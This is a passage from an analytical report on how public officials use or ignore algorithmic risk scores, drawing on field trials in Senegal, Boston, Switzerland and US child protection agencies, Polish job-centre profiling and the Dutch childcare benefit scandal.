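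Every measure described so far takes some of the reviewer's time, so a heavy caseload can undermine all of them. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) reports that earlier research linked harder tasks to greater over-reliance, though task difficulty is not the same as caseload. In the *SimClinician* simulation, a confirmation step added only a small delay, and short time limits sped up decisions even with that step in place.

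Limiting the caseload means that some false claims are never reviewed. Spending 20 minutes on each of 500 claims takes about 167 hours. If the agency allowed 40 minutes per claim with the same staff hours, it could review only 250. Suppose that the 250 highest-scoring claims include 65 of the 100 false ones, and that the extra time lets Reviewer A catch 95 percent of them instead of 90 percent. She would stop 62 false claims instead of 90, and the number of honest people under review would fall from 400 to 185.

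## Field experiments in public agencies

Researchers have tested ranking tools in a few public agencies, with officials working on live cases. The trial closest to a tax office's work took place in Senegal, where inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring formula selected the other half. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report that the audits selected by the formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion than those chosen by inspectors.

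(Those are the revised figures. In the first version, Bachas and colleagues gave 18 points and 89 percent, and some catalogues still carry the old numbers. The revision matters, because 89 percent less would make the formula nearly worthless, while 47 percent less means it found about half as much as the inspectors did. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked the paper for the World Bank, reran the code and reproduced every main table and chart.)

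### How the Senegalese formula worked

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors alone decided which firms to audit, using rules of thumb such as avoiding small firms and those they had audited recently. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the formula that the tax administration began using alongside this method in 2018.

It looked for two kinds of warning sign. One was a discrepancy between a firm's tax return and other records, such as a firm that declares small sales while customs data show large imports. The other was an anomaly, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The formula gave each sign points according to its size, and then added them up:

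*Score* = Σ *v*ₜ *w*ₖ *p*ₖₜ

Here *p*ₖₜ is the firm's points for sign *k* in year *t*, *w*ₖ is the weight of that sign, and *v*ₜ gives recent years slightly more weight. The sum covers ten signs and four years. Discrepancies counted for more than anomalies, because an anomaly such as a low profit margin may only mean that a business is doing badly.

The researchers chose the weights by judgement because they had too few digitised results from past audits to train a model properly, and because they wanted a formula that inspectors could understand. They explained the formula at a workshop and sent inspectors a note listing the indicators. The tool was well explained by the standards of the previous section.

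The trial covered two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and may request information for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's records from the office, often without the firm knowing. The administration split the full audits evenly between the inspectors and the formula. For desk audits, the plan was for each inspector to choose 45 percent of her own programme, with 45 percent coming from the formula and 10 percent from a lottery. (In practice the lottery's share fell from a quarter in 2018 to nothing in 2020.)

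The spreadsheet marked desk audits that inspectors hadn't chosen themselves as "New methods", but inspectors couldn't tell whether the formula or the lottery had chosen them. Inspectors' feelings about algorithms therefore can't explain any difference between the formula's choices and the lottery's.

### Leaving cases undone

The table uses the preliminary counts in the 2022 paper. A "started" audit is one for which the inspector recorded some sign of work.

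| Kind of audit | Who chose the firm | Selected | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 2018–2020 | Formula | 451 | 198 (44%) |
| Full, 2018–2020 | Inspectors | 533 | 304 (57%) |
| Desk, 2018–2019 | Formula | 786 | 249 (32%) |
| Desk, 2018–2019 | Lottery | 364 | 119 (33%) |
| Desk, 2018–2019 | Inspectors | 693 | 346 (50%) |

Inspectors clearly preferred the full audits they had chosen themselves to those the formula chose. The evidence for desk audits is less clear because the counts are rough. For example, one office appears to have started 137 inspector-chosen desk audits in 2018, although its inspectors chose only 132. When Bachas and colleagues used all three years and adjusted for differences between tax offices, the gap between desk audits chosen by inspectors and those chosen by the formula shrank to under two points, which could be chance. The 17-point gap in the final paper seems to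 concern full audits, since the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes the earlier 18-point figure as a gap in full audits.

Inspectors opened desk audits at nearly the same rate for firms chosen by the formula as for firms chosen by lottery. So if they looked at the firms before deciding, the formula's choices didn't seem more promising to them.

Inspectors could avoid a case without rejecting its score. The head of the administration had instructed staff, in a signed guideline, to work through their lists in a set order that mixed the two kinds of case, but nobody could enforce it. An inspector who disliked a case on the list could start another one instead and still not have opened the first by the end of the year. This kind of override leaves no record of a disagreement, so an agency that counted only the decisions in finished cases would miss it.

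Inspectors also added cases of their own. Of the 887 full audits they started, 419 were of firms that were not on the annual programme. Among desk audits, the share was 73 percent. Some of these audits may have followed unforeseeable tip-offs. Even so, the programme, half of which a formula had chosen, would have given an outsider a poor idea of which firms the inspectors were auditing.

Inspectors can leave audits unfinished for reasons other than resistance to the formula. In 2020, they started about 5 percent of the desk audits on the formula's list and about 5 percent of those on their own list. Dislike of the formula can't explain a drop that affected both lists. The pandemic or incomplete records may have caused it.

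### Was the formula bad, or did inspectors try less hard?

The 47 percent shortfall in detected evasion has at least two possible causes. The formula may have selected firms with less evasion to find, or inspectors may have looked less carefully at firms they hadn't chosen themselves.

There is good evidence that inspectors' selections yielded more money because the firms were larger. Their declared revenues were 50 to 80 percent higher than those of the firms selected by the formula, which treated low declared sales as a warning sign. In the preliminary results, the two groups evaded tax at similar rates, and the same rate yields more money from a larger firm. The simulated IRS audits had the same problem, since ranking by the chance of an error found far less tax than ranking by the size of the error.

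The desk audits test the formula more fairly, because inspectors couldn't tell cases chosen by the formula from cases chosen by lottery. Among the audits that inspectors started, those chosen by lottery were 15 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion than those the inspectors chose themselves, and those chosen by the formula were 8 points less likely. The formula therefore seems to have done worse than the inspectors and somewhat better than the lottery, although its 7-point advantage over the lottery could be luck.

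The formula did best on firms with customs records or other outside data. In full audits of these firms, its choices were about ten percentage points more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion. But such data existed for only about 28 percent of taxpayers. For the rest, the formula relied on little more than what the firm had declared, while an inspector might have known, for example, that the firm's car park was always full.

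There are also signs that inspectors put less effort into the cases chosen by the formula. In the 2019 programme, they spent an average of 41 days on cases they had chosen themselves and 19 on the formula's. A later summary by Brockmeyer, one of the researchers, presents the shorter audits as a saving in time and staff. That may be right, because smaller firms are quicker to check. But a taxpayer's bill depends partly on how long an inspector spends on the audit, and the researchers could not make inspectors put equal effort into both groups. They could not change inspectors' career incentives, and the law forbade changing their pay.

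The final paper concludes that the formula's audits were less cost-effective even after counting the time saved, and that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. It attributes the results to inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. The researchers also found that algorithmic selection did not reduce corruption, which weighs against the possibility that inspectors avoided the formula's cases to protect firms that paid them bribes.

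Inspectors who neglected this formula were partly right, because its accuracy deserved little weight, so their neglect was not simply algorithm aversion. However, they did not review the formula's choices one by one. If they had judged each firm on its merits, they should have opened the formula's cases more quickly than the lottery's, at least if the formula was better than chance.

### Showing inspectors the risk flags

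Bachas and colleagues also tested whether information would help inspectors. For some randomly chosen desk audits, inspectors received a readable spreadsheet of all the data the administration held on the firm. For others, they received the three main warning signs the formula had found. The cases included firms the inspectors had chosen themselves.

The information made inspectors about 3.5 percentage points more likely to start an audit, but not noticeably more likely to find evasion or to find more of it. The estimated effect on the chance of finding evasion was under half a percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, so the experiment could have missed a useful benefit.

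Inspectors who read three reasons to suspect a firm did not go on to report more evasion. In the experiments with explanations, by contrast, a fluent argument for a wrong answer made people more likely to accept it. But the inspectors had to document an irregularity and send it to the firm, which then had 30 days to reply, so a warning sign alone would not have been enough to support a report.

### Valuing property in Dakar

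In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found that a formula did much better than officials in a property census conducted with the tax administration in Dakar, Senegal. The trial concerned valuation rather than risk ranking. Officials estimated what a house would rent for, which determines the tax on it, and nobody was under suspicion.

The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two halves. In one half, officials valued each property themselves, asking the occupants about rent where they could. In the other, officials used a tablet to record 18 visible features, such as the state of the fence and whether there was a garage. An algorithm combined these with the building's size and location to estimate its value. For the same properties, the researchers also calculated the value that a "pure rule" would have given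 using only size and location.

Professional assessors had separately valued 2,289 of the properties. The algorithm that used officials' entries had an average gap from the assessors' values 45 percent smaller than that of officials' own estimates, and the pure rule's gap was 56 percent smaller.

When the researchers built the two algorithms from data that assessors had collected, the hybrid, which used more features, predicted values slightly better. It lost this advantage in the field because officials entered features wrongly. The officials never saw the algorithm's estimate, so they couldn't have deferred to it or overridden it.

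An agency that keeps its staff out of the final decision can still depend on them for the facts. If a benefits model uses the number of adults in a household, its score depends on an official recording that number correctly. Measuring how often reviewers override the score would not reveal a recording error.

When officials used their own discretion, they undervalued expensive homes so much that the effective tax rate was 3.8 percent for the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7 percent for the most expensive fifth. Applying the rule without discretion raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6 percent, closer to the 8.6 percent implied by the tax code. Corruption doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the undervaluation, because officials made the same mistake when they valued properties from photographs and nobody could bribe them. They also valued a property 31 percent lower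 when they read that its owner was retired.

Officials had some advantage with the cheapest homes, which the algorithms were more likely to overvalue. They also came closer to the algorithms when they had met the owner or when the property was rented, and could therefore have learned the actual rent. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of homes to officials and using the pure rule for the rest.

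Why did the formula win here and lose in the audit trial? The officials in Dakar were temporary staff with four days of training, whereas the audit inspectors were highly skilled. The algorithms also had much better data. Knebelmann and colleagues trained them on 4,916 professional valuations, while the audit formula relied on weights that people had chosen. (The assessors' values served both to train the algorithms and to judge them, which could flatter the algorithms. The researchers tested them on properties outside the training data, and also retrained them on values from their own surveys. They still beat the officials.)

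### Boston's restaurant inspectors

Officials may not use predictions, even good ones. In early 2016, Boston tried to improve how its health inspectors chose which restaurants to inspect. The inspectors were supposed to visit each restaurant twice a year but had time for only about 40 percent of those visits, so the order of visits mattered.

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with a city's restaurant inspectors. Every two weeks, each inspector ranked the restaurants she planned to visit, and the city added the top choices of two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other combined past violations with data from the review site Yelp. The inspector then received a single list in random order, with instructions to work down it.

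Because inspectors ranked their own choices first, the researchers knew what the inspectors would have done without the algorithms. The list was in random order, so a restaurant's place on it did not indicate its risk. The city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but never mentioned algorithms.

Inspectors completed only 361 of the 1,042 inspections on their lists. They visited 58 percent of the restaurants that they alone had ranked in the top 20, but only 27 percent of those that the more complex algorithm alone had ranked there, and 29 percent for the simple one. (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, an earlier version, gave 61, 31 and 32 percent, apparently because it included restaurants that appeared in more than one ranking.)

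The restaurants inspectors passed over were probably dirtier than the ones they chose. The city gave each violation one, two or five points for severity, with five for serious problems such as insufficient refrigeration. Restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those ranked highly by either algorithm averaged about five points more, equal to one extra serious violation per visit.

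That estimate assumes that the uninspected restaurants were like the inspected ones. If inspectors skipped the algorithms' picks that looked clean, the true gain would be smaller. The researchers found no sign that inspectors had favored the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but couldn't rule out other kinds of selection.

Inspectors mostly explained their departures from the list by saying that it ignored distance. The complaint was fair, since the city encouraged them to group nearby visits. But Glaeser and colleagues found that an unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one an inspector went to next. Inspectors also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or finding the most dangerous violations. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), is slightly more favorable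 to the inspectors. It concludes that they departed from the recommendations partly to serve other goals, but did not substantially improve on those goals overall.

The most likely explanation is that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. They expected problems at older businesses, seafood restaurants and chains. The restaurants they put first had been open for about seven years on average, compared with two or three years for the algorithms' choices. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, because nobody had told the inspectors that algorithms were involved.

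It may still have been good that the inspectors didn't follow the rankings. A record of past violations partly reflects how strict each inspector was. According to the 2019 version, the algorithms were also more likely than inspectors to select restaurants serving ethnic cuisine for inspection. An inspector who ignored the list would have reduced that disparity, whether or not she knew about it.

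### Advice that Swiss caseworkers did not read

A Swiss trial shows that a simple rate of agreement can be misleading. In *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) tested a system that predicted which courses or other schemes would help each unemployed person most. They gave it to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers in several employment offices, and these caseworkers kept full discretion. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports a sample of 35,390 jobseekers in its summary, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*.

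Caseworkers with the system assigned 29 percent of jobseekers to one of the programmes that it rated significantly best. Caseworkers without the system also chose one of those programmes 29 percent of the time, so access to the system did not increase the share. Without a comparison group, an agency might have reported that staff followed the advice in nearly a third of cases.

For nearly two-thirds of jobseekers, the caseworker never looked at the report. This limits how much the trial can show about the effect of the advice itself. If reading a report had made a caseworker six percentage points more likely to choose one of the best programmes, the overall rate would have risen by only about two points.

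According to J-PAL, the researchers offer two explanations. Caseworkers may have trusted their own judgement more, or they may have feared that an outside tool would eventually restrict their freedom. That fear would be sensible, because a caseworker who always follows good advice makes it easier for someone to propose doing without her, but it has no bearing on whether the advice is right for the jobseeker.

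This system recommended help and did not estimate anyone's risk of fraud. A caseworker might later have to answer for ignoring a fraud warning, but probably not for choosing an ordinary training course over a slightly better one.

### A child protection score that staff consulted

Officials sometimes open a tool when its use is voluntary. In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a trial in an American child protection agency with a sample of 4,681. Staff there also had to decide which cases to investigate, and they investigated about 30 percent.

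Teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For a random selection of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to consult or follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by hospital records, so they did not have to rely on the agency's view of which cases deserved investigation. Children had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries when staff handling their cases had access to the risk score, even though the agency did not investigate more families overall.

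Teams with access to the score investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not do this by investigating more high-scoring children.

The score came from past child welfare records that staff could already open, so they could have found the same facts themselves. But they had only minutes for each family, and looking up its history took some of that time. The teams' written notes suggest that when they had the score, they talked more about things it left out, such as who now lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. The improvement was mostly in the more complicated cases.

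A high score also doesn't mean an investigation will help. A family with a long history might already see a social worker every week and gain little from another visit, while a lower-scoring family might urgently need one because a violent partner has just moved in. Grimon and Mills think staff were weighing how much good an investigation would do, while the score predicted only how much danger there was.

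This is the best evidence from any of these trials that officials can use a score without deferring to it. Gaps in harm between groups seemed to halve, but those estimates were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample. Grimon and Mills also calculate that staff with the score did better than the score would have done by itself. They had to model that comparison because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the algorithm decide alone.

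### Why officials neglected tools that volunteers followed

Green and Chen's online participants gave a risk score more weight than their own judgement, while officials in Senegal, Boston and Switzerland mostly kept working as they had before. The Dutch school experiments are a partial exception to this contrast, since about nine in ten participants also overrode the score. Still, there are several reasons to expect officials to respond differently from participants in experiments.

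The most important difference between the laboratory and the field may be how much work it takes to follow the tool. A volunteer who wants to get through 25 profiles quickly can copy the number on the screen. For an inspector in Senegal, following the formula meant months of audits, and one who wanted less work could leave them unopened. The same reluctance to do extra work could therefore lead volunteers to defer to a tool and inspectors to neglect it.

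A benefits reviewer's position is often closer to the volunteer's. She has to approve or refuse each flagged claim, and if she leaves one in the queue, the claimant may go without money. An agency can't assume that she will be sceptical of its model just because tax inspectors elsewhere ignored theirs.

The trials also mostly tested how officials chose whom to examine, rather than how they judged the evidence. In Senegal and Boston, officials disregarded the tool's suggestions by examining someone else. Neither trial measured whether officials who opened a high-risk file then interpreted innocent evidence as a sign of guilt. An inspector who rejected most of the tool's suggestions could still defer to it when reviewing the rest.

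Expertise explains part of the pattern. The Senegalese inspectors knew things about firms that weren't in the formula, and the child protection teams had the details of the latest allegation, while online volunteers had no extra information. But Boston's inspectors had years of experience and still seem to have chosen worse than if they had used a simple average of past violations.

The quality of the tool can't fully explain whether staff used it. Staff neglected a mediocre formula in Senegal and two useful ones in Boston. Child protection staff made good use of their score, which was designed around what they said they needed and saved them work as they used it. Nobody varied these features at random, so we can't tell which mattered most.

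Incentives can lead staff to follow a ranking or to depart from it. Boston's inspectors had some reason to find the worst restaurants, because a complaint from a sick customer meant another inspection, but this wasn't enough to make them follow the list. Smaller nudges may work better than expected. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial in Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which cases were assigned to analysts either by managers or by an algorithm, which did not rank risk. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. But a suggested completion date, which the researchers assigned at random, raised that share by about 4 points. Suggested dates for the audits the formula selected in Senegal might have got more of them started.

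Even when staff are not the obstacle, an accurate model may not raise revenue. The International Growth Centre describes work in India where a model accurately identified "ghost firms", which exist only to issue false invoices, but tax collections did not significantly rise. Audit teams lacked the time and resources to follow up, and some of the model's findings were hard to turn into legal cases.

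Finally, most of these tools were new, and several were pilots. Boston's inspectors used their lists for eight weeks, and none had yet been fired for skipping a restaurant that later caused food poisoning. By contrast, a reviewer whose agency has used the same fraud score for ten years can judge it by its long record of successes and mistakes.

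## Records, transcripts and inquiries from systems in use

Most agencies that use risk scores never run a trial, but their ordinary records can show whether staff follow the scores. The fullest records that researchers have studied come from American child protection and Polish job centres, where the work only partly resembles that of a benefits office. Much of the evidence on benefits agencies comes from inquiries into systems that had gone badly wrong.

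### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which ones a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing staff a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the family again. The screen shows the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen also marks the investigation as mandatory, although staff can still drop the report if a supervisor agrees.

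Some of the scores in the first 17 months were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of real counts. The models could therefore treat a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

| Reports | Share that staff sent for investigation |
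|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, lower than it should have been | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

If staff had relied only on the displayed score, the first two rows would have been the same. Their extra concern seems to have been justified, because more than half of the families investigated after reports in the first row later received services, compared with 15 percent in the second row.

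Staff did not ignore the score. A follow-up study by De-Arteaga and colleagues covered more than 23,000 reports. Among those whose corrected scores were high enough for a mandatory investigation, staff investigated 65 percent before the tool arrived and 77 percent afterwards. For all other reports, the share fell from 61 to 49 percent.

This is some of the best evidence that working officials can use a score and still notice when it is wrong. But the mistake was fairly easy to catch. The fault affected the models' inputs, while staff could still see the correct records in the county's data system. Many of them had also learned the job before there was a score, so they knew how to read those records. A benefits reviewer would have a much harder time if the agency's own database wrongly listed a former partner as still living with the claimant, because the model and the file would contain the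 same error.

The fault also didn't affect families at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict from a family's data whether its score would be wrong, and families with underestimated scores turned out to be at higher risk than others with the same corrected score. Staff may therefore have been responding to danger that even a correct score would have missed. Their decisions are still evidence against blind deference, but this possibility makes it hard to tell how much a wrong score influenced them.

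### The mandatory mark

The last two rows of the table show that staff investigated a smaller share of the reports marked by mistake than of those that deserved the mark. This difference doesn't show that staff recognized the mistakes, because the reports that deserved the mark were more serious to begin with. Finding out whether a mistaken mark had any effect requires comparing the reports that had one with similar reports that had no mark.

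The follow-up study made this comparison and found a slight tendency towards automation bias. The odds of an investigation were about two and a half times as high for reports with a mistaken mark as for comparable reports without one. If staff would otherwise have investigated such a report half the time, the mark would have raised the chance to about 71 percent. These investigations also seemed to lead to services less often than similar ones did.

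Only 41 reports had a mistaken mark, however, so the estimate is very rough. Its p-value of 0.02 met the usual standard for significance but not the stricter one the researchers had chosen. The mark showed staff that the model had rated the child as being in great danger, and it also required them to ask a supervisor before dropping the report. A hotline worker who thought the mark was wrong might still have ordered an investigation to avoid that conversation.

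The strongest Allegheny result is that hotline staff were best at identifying reports that the models had scored too low. Reviewers in benefit agencies can seldom correct this mistake, because most claims with low scores never reach them. Their main task is to recognise claims that scored too high. Allegheny's staff clearly did this only among the very highest scores, where the mandatory mark seems to have discouraged them from doing so.

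Staff decisions also produced a smaller racial gap than the tool's scores alone would have. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of the others, about the same gap as before. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. Staff considered other things besides the score, which happened to produce a smaller gap, but they didn't trust high scores less when a child was Black.

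### Why Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The system measured "employment potential" rather than fraud risk, but counsellors, like benefits reviewers, could accept the computer's result or change it.

Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to the ministry's own count, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. This matches the "just under 1 in 100" in *Poland*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Both figures can be true because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and 0.58 percent of 234 is between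 one and two. Many counsellors therefore knew how to overrule the computer, but few can have done so regularly.

Agreement with the system can't explain much of this. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Two people who interview the same jobseeker for a few minutes won't always agree on her prospects, so even counsellors who liked the system would probably have disagreed with it more than six times in a thousand if they had judged each person independently.

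Counsellors were under pressure to leave profiles unchanged. A counsellor who changed one had to type a justification and saw a green on-screen warning that the system registered every change, which the ministry could then inspect. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less, or about 15 seconds per question. Writing a paragraph of justification would have taken up a good part of the time for the next interview.

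### Disagreeing before the score appears

A counsellor could also influence the result without overruling it, because she entered most of the data. The profile depended on the answers to 24 questions. The system filled in eight answers from existing records, and the counsellor entered the rest after talking to the jobseeker. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from jobseekers, so the counsellor had to choose the option that best fitted what the jobseeker had said.

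The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless man she would tick "too much competition" if his main problem was having no address, or poor job-search skills and self-presentation if it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure he ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. If he said he would commute for three hours provided the pay was good enough, she also had to record that as a yes or no.

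*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some counsellors adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, others treated profiling as one part of a broader assessment, and many let the computer decide. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise reports that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it.

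A profile accepted without changes could therefore come from a counsellor who let the computer decide or from one who had already decided on a profile and chosen answers to produce it. Besides the general weaknesses described earlier, override counts in Poland miss any disagreement that a counsellor expressed through the answers she ticked. Without a count of how often that happened, nobody can correct the 0.58 percent figure for it.

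These workarounds did not amount to a safeguard. They may have helped when the system was wrong, and it probably often was. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the system's data were unreliable and that its designers had fitted the formula to their own assumptions. But the third profile, which covered about a third of the unemployed, led to almost no help in practice. A counsellor who quietly steered a homeless man into it made a serious decision about him, and he couldn't see which answers she had ticked and had no appeal procedure.

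Benefit agencies run the same risk wherever an official enters facts into a model and then reviews its result. She might record a lodger as a partner because the two people seemed evasive, and then take the resulting high score as confirmation of her suspicion.

In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling rules, holding that parliament should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on human oversight has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their circumstances. The Polish evidence supports her, because a psychological experiment would have revealed little about the green warning or the ministry's inspections.

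### What Colorado caseworkers said about the scores

Recordings of staff at work can reveal disagreements that never reach the files. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 child protection meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams discussed 207 reports of abuse or neglect, for an average of about 12 minutes each. They read the family's history and the new report, and discussed whether to investigate. In meetings chosen at random, they then looked up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter care within two years.

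Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with what the team had decided. One caseworker remarked that a low score "sounds about right". People tend to check a calculation only when they dislike the answer, and a reviewer who does this will miss cases where she and the model are wrong in the same way.

Scores in the middle of the range had little effect. A team that was unsure about a complicated report looked up the score and found an 8, which didn't help. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The teams had to choose between investigating and doing nothing, and a middling score gave them no reason to prefer either.

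In the transcripts, staff discussed only the score, although the screen also showed how likely a child with each score was to enter care. That likelihood was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. Giving reviewers a plain probability, such as one false claim in five, may therefore help less than it seems reasonable to expect.

Caseworkers had their longest discussions about scores that surprised them. They usually kept their decision and looked for something wrong with the score. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or that it did not account for the family's present circumstances. One team dropped a report with a score of 19 because the worrying events were old and the agency had already investigated them.

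Eiermann and colleagues call this rationalising, and some of it probably was. Several caseworkers had never read the training material and were partly guessing how the score worked. But they were right about one of their main complaints, that the score used nothing from the new report. It couldn't reflect an injury that a teacher had noticed that morning. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, teams with a score also seemed to talk more about what it left out, and fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. A caseworker who says the score misses something may be making an excuse or using good judgement. The Colorado transcripts don't show which, because Eiermann and colleagues didn't report what later happened to the children.

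The researchers identified only two reports on which a score changed the team's decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team switched from dropping the report to acting on it. In another meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score". Here too, staff had a reason to give in to a high score whether or not they believed it.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with high scores, and found no significant association (p = 0.72). But the test included so few reports that, within its margin of error, the odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence, though the staff knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more inclined to give reasons for what they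 did.

### At the top of a ranked list

In Colorado, every report went to a team, whatever its score, and the teams paid most attention to the highest scores. A benefits reviewer sees mostly high-scoring claims, so the teams' indifference to middling scores is little evidence that she would disregard the scores she sees. Both of the changed decisions in Colorado went towards intervention. If high scores influence her at all, they are therefore more likely to make her refuse an honest claimant than approve a false claim.

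A very high score can also seem more conclusive than it is. Even in the top band in Colorado, about two-thirds of children would not enter care within two years. In the earlier example of an agency with 500 referrals, four in five of the highest-scoring claims were legitimate.

Reviewers might adapt. Someone who sees no score below 0.56 all year may come to treat 0.60 as ordinary and take notice only at 0.95. That would restore some of the scepticism that caseworkers showed towards an 8 or a 12. But reviewers can adapt this way only if they see the scores, not just a single label such as Smart Check's.

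The Colorado teams also formed a view before they saw the score, and they did so as a group. Many benefits reviewers have neither protection. In the Spanish experiments, people who judged first often changed their judgment to match a wrong rating once they saw it, but they were volunteers judging alone. A caseworker who has just argued her position in front of colleagues may find it harder to drop. The Colorado study didn't compare the teams with caseworkers who saw the score first, so it can't show how much either protection contributed.

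### How the Dutch childcare benefit model chose its cases

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which prompted Amsterdam to design Smart Check so carefully, is the best-known failure in this field. The tax administration, which ran the benefit, used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy, which covers not only fraud but also mistakes such as a parent's wrong guess at her working hours.

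According to papers on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's website for official publications, the benefits office loaded its draft decisions into the model each month, shortly before paying rent and childcare benefits. The model scored each decision's risk, and the office sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for manual handling. It withheld the formal decision and the money until an employee had dealt with the case. As with the IRS's refund freezes, families' payments were held up before any official had looked at their applications.

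The office did not send some applications with high scores to staff for review. According to a letter to parliament, also on Officiële bekendmakingen, it left out applications in which nothing had changed, those already under objection and those that staff had recently checked. The letter states that finding out how a high score affected people requires looking at the applications that staff examined.

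According to Eerste Kamer (2024), a Dutch senate document, employees always decided by hand whether somebody was entitled to the benefit. By the definition used here, the entitlement decision had a human in the loop for the whole life of the model, but the decision to delay payment did not.

### What Dutch staff knew

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the official who had to review a high-scoring case received no information about why the score was high. Investigators later found, in a report published on Officiële bekendmakingen, that only a small circle of employees understood what drove the scores. In the early years, colleagues sometimes shared risk scores within the benefits office without properly recording the decision to share them, so it is now hard to establish who knew a family's score when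 they judged its case.

The missing reasons mattered because of the kind of people the model selected. Officiële bekendmakingen's *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compares selected applicants with others:

| | Selected applicants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Had a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average welfare payment | €1,172 | €123 |
| Child registered at the applicant's address | 91% | 99% |

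Applications reached the official as high-risk cases without reasons, so she had to search for whatever was supposed to be wrong. If she had been told that a child was registered at another address, she could have checked this and asked the mother about it. If she had been told that an application scored highly because the mother was single and on welfare, she might have realised that she had no evidence of a mistake.

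According to Amnesty, the Dutch official knew that a case had been flagged as suspicious but not why. She therefore could neither test the suspicion nor start with an open mind. DWP's reviewers aren't told why their model flags a case either, but they can't be sure that it flagged the one they are reviewing.

Amnesty International also found that the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and adapted itself over time without meaningful human oversight. If the model learned partly from staff decisions, any deference or prejudice in them would have affected later scores.

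### The rule behind the reviewer's decision

A careful and independent reviewer would not have protected many of these families, because the rules required a harsh result. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. For years, the tax administration held that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share was entitled to no benefit. The highest administrative court abandoned this reading of the law only in October 2019.

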